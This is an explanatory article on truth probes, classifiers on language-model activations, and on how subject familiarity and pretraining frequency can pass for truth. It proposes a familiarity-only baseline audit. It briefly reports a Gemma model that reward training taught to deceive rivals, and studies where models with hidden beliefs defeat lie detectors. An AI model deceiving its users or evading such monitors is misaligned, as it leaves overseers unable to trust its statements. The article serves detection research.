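# Familiarity and Pretraining Frequency as Confounds in Truth Probes for Language Models

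## What a truth probe is and how familiarity can pass for truth

A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to predict whether a statement, or an answer the model has given, is true. Language models can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones, so researchers look for a signal of truth inside the network that might flag a chatbot's errors or expose a model that deceives its users. Jayabahu (2026) notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that such monitors need little compute and leave the model unchanged, and that some transfer well to kinds of deception absent from their training data.

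A statement's truth is usually correlated with its other properties. Language models, for example, answer correctly far more often about famous people and places than about obscure ones. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting how well known the subject is, without any information about whether the claim is correct. This makes familiarity a confound, meaning a variable that is correlated with the one being studied and can be mistaken for it.

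### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The numbers at a given token and layer are the model's activations there. Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token in each. Because information flows only forward, only the vector at "round" in "The earth is round" can contain information from the whole sentence. Probes therefore usually read the last token or the full stop, at a middle or late layer.

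Training a probe starts with statements already known to be true or false. The researcher runs each one through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, saves one activation vector $x$, and labels it 1 for true or 0 for false. Logistic regression, the most common method, then looks for a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that bring $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ as close as possible to the labels, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

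A simpler method takes the mean vector of the true statements ($\mu^+$) minus that of the false ones ($\mu^-$) as the probe, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, and gives a statement with vector $x$ the score $\theta \cdot x$. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found this about as accurate as logistic regression on larger models, and better at finding directions that affect the model's behaviour. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident as it is for true statements. With probes from one training set of city statements and their negations, the difference of means reached 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33.

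Whichever method a researcher picks, only the labels guide it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe learns to predict the label, which matches the truth only as far as the data make it.

Finished probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. Flipping the sign of the scores changes an AUROC of $a$ to $1-a$, so a probe at 0.02 carries as much information as one at 0.98. AUROC also needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", whereas accuracy can change considerably with the cut-off. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested a classifier on 245 sentences that a model had written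 itself. Its AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% with the cut-off at 0.5 and rose to 71% with the cut-off at about 0.88. At the lower cut-off, the classifier had labelled about 70% of the sentences true, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was accepting any plausible sentence.

Jayabahu built an unusually clean case of a probe whose score has two possible meanings. In a small game the prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted on those trials alone could be tracking either. Jayabahu applied one to rival trials in a Gemma-2-9B model that reward training had taught to deceive every rival, and it scored 0.006 as a truth detector. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. (It also had about twice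 as many examples, so the comparison cannot settle how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.)

### The founding papers and their later fortunes

Burns, Ye and colleagues began this line of work with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote two versions of each yes-no question, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". Without using truth labels, they searched for a direction in the activations along which the two versions' probabilities add up to one and neither is one half. This gave 71.2% accuracy on average, compared with 67.2% for querying the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels, which they treated as a ceiling. Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 labeled statements on six topics and a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They always tested on a topic left out of training, and accuracy was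 71% for one language model and 83% for another.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods on LLaMA-30B and found reasons to doubt them. Supervised probes that scored around 0.82 on scientific facts fell to between 0.37 and 0.41 on negations of such facts, which is below chance. The unsupervised method scored 50% to 57%, mostly because it detected whether a sentence contained a negation. They also listed properties that would fit the training labels as well as truth does, among them "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Marks and Tegmark answered part of this with cleaner data that included negated statements. They found that probes for larger models could carry over from one subject to another, with probes trained on number comparisons reaching over 95% accuracy on Spanish vocabulary.

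Later work gives more support to the claim that models encode truth than to the claim that probes can reliably detect it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy network on data where true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. If full-size models learn in the same order, a probe may find no truth signal for facts too rare for the model to memorize.

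Two studies cast doubt on the reliability of lie detectors. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and found that the performance of every detector based on activations or output probabilities dropped sharply. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and found that many of the eight earlier probes they tried failed on them. Neither study is about familiarity, but von Klinski and colleagues ask for training data in which truth is no longer correlated with confounding concepts, and that remedy also applies to fame.

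A probe that outperforms the model's own answers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Liu, Casper and colleagues (*Cognitive Dissonance*, 2023) found that much of the advantage came from better-calibrated confidence on uncertain questions. They also caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the feature it detects.

### Four things that are easy to run together

Entity familiarity is how well the model recognizes a person, place or thing, regardless of what a sentence claims about it. Models appear to have internal signals for this. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) defines familiarity slightly more broadly, as the likelihood that the model encountered related claims or entities during pretraining. It separates familiarity from truth by using statements about fiction, which can be very familiar but have no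 real-world truth value. Entity popularity, such as Wikipedia page views, is only a proxy measured outside the model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 models assign to an entity's name and found an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean the same order.

Fact frequency is how often a fact appears in the pretraining data. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the subject and object appear together. Sentence likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the exact string of words. Perplexity is calculated from that likelihood, adjusted for length, and measures how surprising the text is per token. Truth is whether the claim is correct, which can't be determined from the other three.

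The sentences below each make one of the four the odd one out. The entries for familiarity and fact frequency are judgements, not counts.

| Sentence | Entity familiarity | Fact frequency | Sentence likelihood | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | **high** | low | low | false |
| Bananas are yellow | high | **low** | high | true |
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | high | high | **low** | true |
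| The city of Paris is not in France | high | high | high | **false** |

Durant is a famous basketball player, so the subject is familiar, but the rest of the sentence is flawed. Azaria and Mitchell found that the model OPT-6.7b gave it about a sixtieth of the probability of the correct version. The banana example comes from a 2012 finding by Lin and colleagues, which *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) recounts. Writers mention "yellow banana" less often than "green banana" because readers already know that bananas are yellow, so a well-known fact can have a low count of mentions. The sentence about water has a low probability mainly because it is long. OPT-6.7b gave it roughly 400,000 times less probability than the short, false sentence "Humans don't need water". Marks and Tegmark observed that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the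 most probable country, because Paris and France are so strongly associated that the "not" hardly affects the prediction.

Marks and Tegmark used this last observation to test whether their probes were only detecting likelihood. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.85 for their plain statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish translations. For the negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. A probe trained on likely versus unlikely text did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on data where probability and truth diverged, whereas truth probes for the larger models generally carried over. This is decent evidence that likelihood alone does not explain truth probes, at least for the LLaMA-2 models tested.

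In Marks and Tegmark's city data, every city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so recognizing the city could not have helped the probe. Recognizing a familiar pairing of city and country could have helped, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that some models represent something like "close association" at an intermediate stage. They also concede that their simple statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". Subjects are no longer balanced when a researcher trains a probe on a model's own answers, labelled right or wrong, because each question yields only one answer and most of the "right" labels go to famous subjects.

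### A constructed example

In a made-up example, a model answers 1,000 questions about famous subjects and gets 80% right, then answers 1,000 about obscure subjects and gets 20% right. That makes 1,000 right answers, 800 of them about famous subjects, and 1,000 wrong answers, 200 of them about famous subjects. Each answer gets a score of 1 if its subject is famous and 0 if not.

Suppose we draw one right and one wrong answer at random. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the right answer has a famous subject and the wrong one an obscure subject, so the score ranks them correctly. With probability 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, both subjects are famous or both are obscure, so the score ties, which counts as half. With the remaining probability of 0.04, the right answer has the obscure subject and the wrong one the famous subject, so the score ranks them incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2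 = 0.80, even though the score contains nothing about the answers.

Within the famous group alone the AUROC is 0.50, since every item ties, and the same goes for the obscure group.

Real models can come close to this. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the subjects of questions to LLaMA-3-8B into three bands by monthly Wikipedia page views. Correct answers made up 5% of the lowest band and 52% of the highest. Assuming those two bands held equal numbers of questions, a score based only on the band would reach an AUROC of about 0.79 across them. Another 14% of the highest band were associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers driven by a strong learned association with the subject and are hard to detect.

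The imbalance also finds its way into a trained probe. Take the invented numbers again and suppose, as a simplification, that being right adds a vector $a$ to the activation and having a famous subject adds a vector $b$. The difference of means is then

$$\theta = a + (0.8 - 0.2)\,b = a + 0.6\,b.$$

So the probe includes 60% of the familiarity vector even though the model has a good truth signal. If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, a right answer about an obscure subject scores $|a|^2$ on average, and a wrong one about a famous subject scores $0.6|b|^2$. The wrong answer scores higher once $b$ is more than about 1.3 times as long as $a$. Logistic regression is more flexible, and could give $b$ no weight if $a$ separated every right answer from every wrong one. Where $a$ is noisy, giving $b$ some weight improves the predictions, because a famous subject raises the odds of a right answer from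 even to four to one.

### Four kinds of test item

Statements can be true or false, and their subjects can be famous or obscure, which gives four kinds of item. Azaria and Mitchell mention Tiztoutine, a small Moroccan town that a model had placed in Niger. It works well as the obscure subject, with Casablanca as the famous one.

| Item | Example | Pure truth probe | Pure familiarity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
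| Famous-true | Casablanca is in Morocco | high | high |
| Famous-false | Casablanca is in Niger | low | high |
| Rare-true | Tiztoutine is in Morocco | high | low |
| Rare-false | Tiztoutine is in Niger | low | low |

The two probes agree on famous-true and rare-false items, which make up 80% of the invented data. They disagree on the rest. Comparing the kinds in pairs turns this into AUROC values:

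| True items against false items | Share of all pairs | Pure truth probe | Pure familiarity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous-true against rare-false | 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Famous-true against famous-false | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rare-true against rare-false | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rare-true against famous-false | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All pairs together | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The truth probe column assumes that the model has learned the facts. If it never learned where Tiztoutine is, its activations may contain no information about the town's location. A low score on rare-true items would then reflect a gap in what the model learned rather than a fault in the probe.

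In practice, a probe may well track a mixture of familiarity and truth. For example, a probe could rank every famous item above every rare one and, within each group, every true item above every false one. Its overall AUROC would be 0.64 + 0.32 = 0.96, and its AUROC within each group would be 1.0. Yet it would rank every famous falsehood above every rare truth, so any single cut-off would either accept all the famous falsehoods or reject all the rare truths.

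## Checking whether truth and familiarity are correlated in the probe's data

In the invented example, 80% of the right answers were about famous subjects. How researchers build a real dataset mostly determines whether it has a similar imbalance, which they can measure before training a probe.

### Two ways to build truth data

Researchers build many truth datasets by writing statements from a table of facts. Azaria and Mitchell took "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" from a periodic table and made a false version by replacing the 1 with a random wrong number, 34. This method lets the same subject appear in both true and false statements, as in Marks and Tegmark's city data, so the subject's familiarity can't predict the label. The frequency of the fact can still predict it, because far more documents mention Lyon together with France than with Peru.

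The objects of the sentences, here the countries, can also be unbalanced. Suppose a table lists 100 cities, 50 of them in China and one in each of 50 other countries, and the researcher picks each false country at random from the list of country names. China then appears in 50 true statements and, on average, one false statement. A probe that detects only "China" would reach an AUROC of about 0.75. Shuffling the true countries among the cities, so that no city keeps its own, avoids the problem because each country then appears equally often in true and false statements.

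The other method is to ask the model questions and label its answers right or wrong. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) did this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions such as "What is George Rankin's occupation?". Between 11% and 27% of the answers were right, depending on the model. This method doesn't balance subjects across right and wrong answers, so if the model makes more errors on obscure subjects, entity familiarity predicts the label. The paper left the link between popularity and its confidence estimates to future work.

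### How well frequency predicts a correct answer

Two studies found that language models make more errors on obscure subjects. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the PopQA question set from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but its davinci-003 version got only 19% right on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A smaller model from the GPT-Neo family, with 20 billion parameters, got 16% of those right, so greater size barely helped. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that contain both the question's entities and the answer's. Accuracy rose with the count, and they report both correlational and causal evidence for the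 link.

Mallen and colleagues also measured the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's popularity and whether the model answered correctly. It was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. The correlation was generally stronger in larger models, so the confound may be worse for probes of more capable models.

A correlation $r$ can be turned into a rough AUROC, which makes it easier to compare with a probe's score. If log popularity follows a bell curve with the same spread among right and wrong answers, and the model gets a fraction $p$ of the questions right, the two curves are $d$ standard deviations apart, where

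$$d = \frac{r}{\sqrt{p(1-p)(1-r^2)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r = 0.4$ and $p = 0.35$, $d$ is about 0.91 and the AUROC about 0.74. A probe scoring 0.74 on those answers would be doing no better than page views.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the pretraining documents that mention its subject and object together. The correlation between the log of this count and the probability of correct recall was weak at 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, 0.95 at 30,000 steps, and 0.93 at the last checkpoint they studied, after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training.

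This number isn't comparable to the 0.4 for page views, though it looks much stronger. A single fact is either recalled or not, so a probability of recall has to be calculated over a group of facts, and averaging over the group removes most of the scatter between individual facts.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model would recall each fact, using only a frequency cut-off chosen separately for each language. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 84%, and they describe frequency as a strong predictor for many languages. I find this less impressive given their error counts. After they removed facts whose names were spelled the same in another language, 914 English facts remained, of which the model recalled 747. The frequency rule labelled 751 correctly, only four more than always guessing "recalled" would. It identified only 11 of the 167 facts that the model failed to recall.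 In Korean, where the model recalled few facts, the rule labelled only one more of the 1,196 facts correctly than always guessing "not recalled" would.

Frequency predicts recall very well on average but sometimes poorly for individual facts. The counts also show why a familiarity baseline should be reported as an AUROC. Accuracy can look high simply because one label is much more common than the other.

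### Where the link weakens or reverses

The relationship between popularity and accuracy depends on the type of question. For PopQA questions asking who directed a film, accuracy rose clearly with popularity. For questions asking which country something is in, Mallen and colleagues found no trend, and accuracy was high throughout. They suspect that models often guess the country from clues in the name. A dataset that mixes the two types therefore has a further confound, since a probe could score better by detecting that a question is about countries.

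Frequency can also affect which answer a model gives. Chan, Huang and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, 2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in their pretraining data. They trained small models from scratch and, at regular points in training, fitted a regression that predicted the model's choice from three features: how often each entity had appeared so far, which name came first, and the true values.

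The models first picked the more frequent entity, then whichever name was in a certain position, and finally the correct entity if the training data contained enough examples of the task. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared, the frequency phase became much weaker, which is good evidence that the distribution of the data causes it. Late in training, models trained on natural frequencies were still more accurate when the correct entity was the more frequent one.

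The same order largely held in OLMo-2, a family of openly documented models trained on natural text. At the earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter version, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 variants of the task. These included eight of the nine in which the correct answer is the entity with the smaller value, where picking the more frequent entity is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues caution that they tested only comparisons, and that equalizing frequencies also changed the topics of the training text.

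For probe data, this suggests checking the popularity of the subject and the popularity of the answer separately. A model is more likely to answer correctly when the subject is famous. But if it tends to name something famous when it doesn't know the answer, its wrong answers will more often be famous entities.

Even the link between a famous subject and accuracy can reverse when the model chooses what to assert. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list the facts they knew about an entity, with the option of returning an empty list. Another model then checked the claims against Wikipedia and web pages. Precision is the share of claims that those texts support. They measured popularity by the number of statements about the entity on Wikidata and tested 200 entities in each of three bands:

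| Model | Precision, least popular | Precision, middle | Precision, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |

GPT-5.4 became less precise as popularity rose, DeepSeek V3.2 became more precise, and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed. Each number comes from 500 sampled claims, so chance could move it by about four percentage points either way. GPT-5.4's seven-point drop from the least to the most popular band is probably real, but I wouldn't draw conclusions from its changes from one band to the next.

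One plausible explanation is that GPT-5.4 states only safe facts about obscure entities and more detailed ones about famous entities. Its recall, the share of reference facts it mentioned, rose from 34% to 47%. Unsupported claims are also not always false. In the main experiments, which used a different model as the judge, the texts contradicted only 7% of claims and neither confirmed nor contradicted 44%.

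If a dataset contained equal numbers of claims from each band, scoring claims by band alone would give an AUROC of about 0.47 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3.2. Both are close to chance and far below the 0.74 estimated for davinci-003. The models differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the idea that familiarity predicts correctness less well when a model can leave out facts it hasn't learned. Researchers have to measure the link between familiarity and correctness again for each model and each way of collecting answers.

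### Harder falsehoods and the model's own sentences

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tried to improve both kinds of truth data. They repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got very similar results, but objected that random substitution produces absurd falsehoods that a language model would be unlikely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

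To get more plausible false statements, they used the same tables to build every possible alternative to each true statement. They then computed the perplexity of each candidate under the model being tested. If the true statement was not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, they dropped the fact on the assumption that the model hadn't learned it. Otherwise, they kept the false candidates whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true statement, cut the list to the most plausible few, and picked one at random with weights $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the perplexity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For tantalum, whose chemical symbol is Ta, the original dataset had the false symbol Cs and the new one had Tm.

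The probes lost accuracy on the harder statements but still worked. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, probes that Servedio and colleagues trained on the original statements averaged 83% accuracy on held-out topics from the original data and 74% on the harder statements. Probes trained on harder statements averaged 77%. For OPT-6.7b, the best average fell from 71% to 65%.

In the harder data, false statements often had lower perplexity than true ones, so a probe that detected only low perplexity should have done no better than guessing. I think this is fairly good evidence that the probes read something other than likelihood. It is weaker evidence against a fact-frequency confound, because a true pairing can be more frequent in the pretraining data even when the sentence is no less surprising. Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that models often give similar perplexity to text they have and haven't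 seen, which makes perplexity a less reliable test of what a model has learned. Some topics also had few sentences, with only 116 about animals for Llama-2-7B.

Probes did much worse on sentences that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked the model each quiz question from TriviaQA ten times, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers against the reference. They kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. Across the five layers they tested, probes trained on the model-written sentences averaged between 55% and 59% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Choosing a better cut-off didn't help, and results on two other question sets were similar.

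Their filter happens to remove much of the familiarity confound. Each question has nearly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the popularity of a question's subject can't predict the label. The Llama-2-7B data, for example, contain both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". Near-chance accuracy is what one would expect if probes on labelled answers usually depend on familiarity, but there are other explanations. The filter keeps only questions the model answers inconsistently, where any truth signal is likely to be weak, and grading errors by GPT-4o mini would also lower the scores. Training and testing the same probes on unfiltered answers, alongside a familiarity baseline, would help distinguish these explanations.

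### The audit, step by step

1. **Record popularity for every item.** Wikipedia page views will do for most models, and document counts are an option where the pretraining data are public. PopQA already lists page views for both the subject and the object of each question. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) averages the two to rank questions, but an audit should keep them apart, since they may be related to the label in opposite ways. When the data are a model's own answers, the object to look up is the one the model named. PopQA's object figures are for the correct answer, which is the wrong entity for every mistake.

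2. **Compare popularity across the labels.** Page views vary enormously, so it helps to take logarithms and sort the items into bands. The researcher then computes the share of true items in each band, separately for each type of question. In curated data with matched pairs, the shares should be equal for subjects, and if they aren't, something such as a later filter has probably removed one half of some pairs. The objects and the number of documents containing both names still need checking.

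3. **Train the familiarity-only baseline.** This is a classifier that gets the popularity numbers and nothing else. With $v_s$ and $v_o$ as the page views of the subject and object, logistic regression fits

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(1+v_s) + \beta_2 \log(1+v_o)\big).$$

The baseline should use the same training and test items as the probe. If the share of true items rises and then falls across the bands, the bands make better inputs than a single logarithm. For curated data, I would add the number of documents that mention the subject and object together, if available.

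4. **Set the two AUROCs side by side.** Both should come from the same test items. To see whether the gap between them could be chance, the researcher can resample the test subjects many times and recompute it each time. Resampling subjects is safer than resampling single items, because several statements about one city aren't independent.

### What each outcome permits one to conclude

| Baseline AUROC | Probe AUROC | Conclusion |
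|---|---|---|
| near 0.5 | well above 0.5 | The popularity measure does not explain the probe's score |
| well above 0.5 | about the same | The score is no evidence that the probe reads truth |
| well above 0.5 | clearly higher | The probe reads something that the popularity measure misses |
| well above 0.5 | lower | Page views predict the labels better than the probe does |

A baseline near 0.5 is evidence only about the familiarity measure used to compute it. When each subject appears in one true and one false statement, subject popularity always gives a baseline of 0.5, but the probe could still be detecting how often the subject and object appear together. The overall baseline can also be 0.5 if familiar statements are more often true in one question type and more often false in another.

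Roughly equal scores don't show that the probe reads familiarity, either. On the invented data, where the baseline scores 0.80, a noisy truth detector could also score 0.80. Unlike the baseline, it would still score 0.80 when tested only on famous subjects or only on obscure ones.

The third row is the easiest to overinterpret. Page views are a rough proxy for what a model recognizes, while a probe reads the model's activations directly, so the probe could beat the baseline just by measuring familiarity more accurately. Subtracting the baseline from the probe's score also doesn't show how much truth contributes to it. The mixed probe described earlier scored 0.96 against a baseline of 0.80, but it still ranked every famous falsehood above every rare truth.

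The audit's result also applies only to the data audited. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on answers where fame correlates with correctness, then uses it on text where the correlation is reversed, as in GPT-5.4's lists of facts. Any part of the probe's score that came from familiarity would then lower its AUROC. The researcher can detect the reversal by applying the original baseline to the new data without refitting it, because the baseline's AUROC will fall below 0.5.

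## Measuring how familiar a fact or an entity is to a model

The audit needs a measure of how familiar each item is to the model. The ideal measure is the number of training documents that state the fact clearly about the right subject. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls this "effective mention frequency" but could not observe it directly. Researchers therefore use approximations, and those that are easy to compute mostly measure how famous the subject is.

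### Counting names in the training data

When a developer publishes its training data, anyone can count how often a name appears in it. Scanning trillions of tokens for every name would be slow, so search tools build an index once and reuse it. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. All the copies of "Casablanca is in Morocco" are next to each other in the list, so the tool can count them by finding where that block begins and ends. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the 5 trillion tokens it covers. It can be searched from disk without a GPU. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index of the raw characters instead of tokens, which also works from disk on machines with little memory.

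Both tools count exact strings, but an entity can have several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often an entity appears under any name with how often one particular name appears. In Pythia-12B, a model with public training data, both counts correlated with accuracy, but the entity's total correlated more strongly. Adding up the counts for all of an entity's known names is therefore better than counting only one.

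Counts over a whole dataset don't show what a model had seen partway through training, so Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched OLMo's training batches in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took 900 processors about a day. This is probably unnecessary for a finished model, because What's In My Big Data, a tool that already indexes OLMo's training data, gave nearly the same counts of how often two names appear together. Its counts were slightly higher because it looks for both names anywhere in a document, while training often splits a document into several pieces.

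The same count can also mean different things for different models. Merullo and colleagues studied when one linear function per type of fact can reproduce how a model gets from a subject, such as France, to an object, such as Paris. In OLMo-7B, this was consistently possible once the subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000. Counts are therefore better for ranking facts within one model than for comparing models.

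### Counting the subject and object together

The number of texts that contain both names only approximates the number that state the fact, but Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work that found the approximation quite accurate. Studies differ in how close together the names must be. What's In My Big Data can count pairs within a document. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, used a window of 50 words, and *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) required both names to be in the same sentence. Widening the window catches facts that are spread over two sentences, but it also counts more texts that mention both names without stating the fact.

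Counting how often a subject and its answer appear together seems to be worth the extra work. In *LMEnt* (2025), the number of text chunks containing both tracked accuracy on PopQA better than the subject's page views did. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between their measure of linearity and the pair count, compared with 0.66 for the subject count and 0.59 for the object count. They averaged over types of fact, such as capital cities, so the correlations for individual facts are probably weaker.

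However, a pair count doesn't show how the two entities are related in the text. A scientist's name may appear more often with the city where she worked than with the city where she was born, so the false statement that she was born in the city where she worked would have the higher count. Many associated hallucinations come from this kind of error. A low count also doesn't always mean poor recall. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo's data, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples.

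### Page views, language editions and graph links

When a model's training data are secret, researchers use outside measures of entity popularity. Wikipedia page views are free and take one lookup per entity, but they count readers rather than mentions. Views from after the training data end can also make an entity look more familiar to the model than it is. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts only views from July 2015 to December 2024, when OLMo's training data end, and gives Greenland as an example of an entity whose popularity can rise after that date.

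Another measure is the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity. Li compared it with English page views, using questions about universities, bridges, journals and other entities from Wikidata. (Li calls these questions "probes", but they are not classifiers.) Across 557 questions, the number of language editions correlated at 0.502 with how well models recognized the facts. English page views were available for 78 of the questions, where they correlated at 0.774. In a regression on those 78 questions with both measures, language editions added almost nothing (coefficient −0.003).

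This is decent evidence for preferring page views, but the sample is only 78 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.774 runs from about 0.67 to 0.85. Entities with English page-view data may also differ from the others, so the difference between 0.774 and 0.502 is only a rough estimate.

Li suggests that page views do better because they approximate the amount of English writing about an entity, and the training data are mostly English. If so, English page views will underestimate how familiar a Korean television presenter is to a model trained on a lot of Korean text, and Korean page views will overestimate it for a model trained on little. Researchers who know the mix of training languages could weight the page views for each language accordingly.

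Another measure is an entity's in-degree in a knowledge graph, the number of links that point to it. A knowledge graph is a database in which entities are points and facts are links between them, so "Casablanca is in Morocco" adds one link pointing to Morocco. Du and colleagues argue that graphs are more precise than searches of training data, which are noisy and take a lot of computation. They measured how easily text in the prompt could change a Pythia model's answers about an entity. Answers tended to be harder to change when the entity and the answer often appeared together in the training data, though the rank correlation was only −0.23. Counting an entity's links in the YAGO graph gave a similar pattern.

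The links in a knowledge graph depend on what its builders included. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *KGHaluBench* that Wikidata under-represents entities from outside the English-speaking world. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts by having a DeepSeek model propose facts and checking them against Wikidata. In-degree in this graph may therefore partly reflect which facts DeepSeek tends to propose.

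### How well the outside measures agree

Zhang and colleagues compared in-degree with 2024 page views and with how often each entity's name appeared in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. They used the 35,868 entities for which all three numbers were above zero.

| Measures compared | Correlation of logarithms | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree and text count | 0.413 | 0.308 |
| In-degree and page views | 0.260 | 0.235 |
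| Page views and text count | 0.335 | 0.351 |

These correlations are all positive but weak. In-degree and page views share only about 7% of their variance (0.26 squared). The measures agreed better for the most famous entities. Eight of the ten with the highest text counts were also in the top tenth by in-degree. But ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 links and appeared only once in the sampled text. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the small sample of about 100 million tokens, or one for every 20,000 in OLMo's training data. Counts over a full training set might agree better with page views.

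Even a combination of many measures predicts models' scores imperfectly. Robertson and colleagues merged seven statistics, including page views, links and article length, into one popularity score, then adjusted it for the type of entity and the kind of fact. The resulting estimate of difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.403 with the models' scores on new questions. The correlation is negative, as expected, since harder questions should get lower scores, but the estimate leaves most of the variation unexplained. Scores on single questions are noisy, so even a perfect measure of familiarity would have a correlation well short of −1.

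### Asking the model itself

Perplexity needs no outside data, only access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. For a text of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log P(t_\ell \mid t_1, \dots, t_{\ell-1})\right).$$

The average log-probability a model assigns to the tokens of a name alone, which is minus the logarithm of the name's perplexity, gives a rough measure of how familiar the entity is to the model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* used this measure and found that its rank correlation with page views averaged 0.70 across 22 models. The correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 and was generally higher for larger models.

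The perplexity of a whole sentence is harder to interpret because it also depends on wording and spelling. "Morocco is where Tiztoutine is" will usually have a higher perplexity than "Tiztoutine is in Morocco", and so will a misspelled version. Neither change affects how often the fact appeared in training. Researchers should therefore compare perplexity only between correctly spelled sentences with the same template. Even then, perplexity measures familiarity only indirectly. The section on rare but true facts covers a study that checked it against corpus counts.

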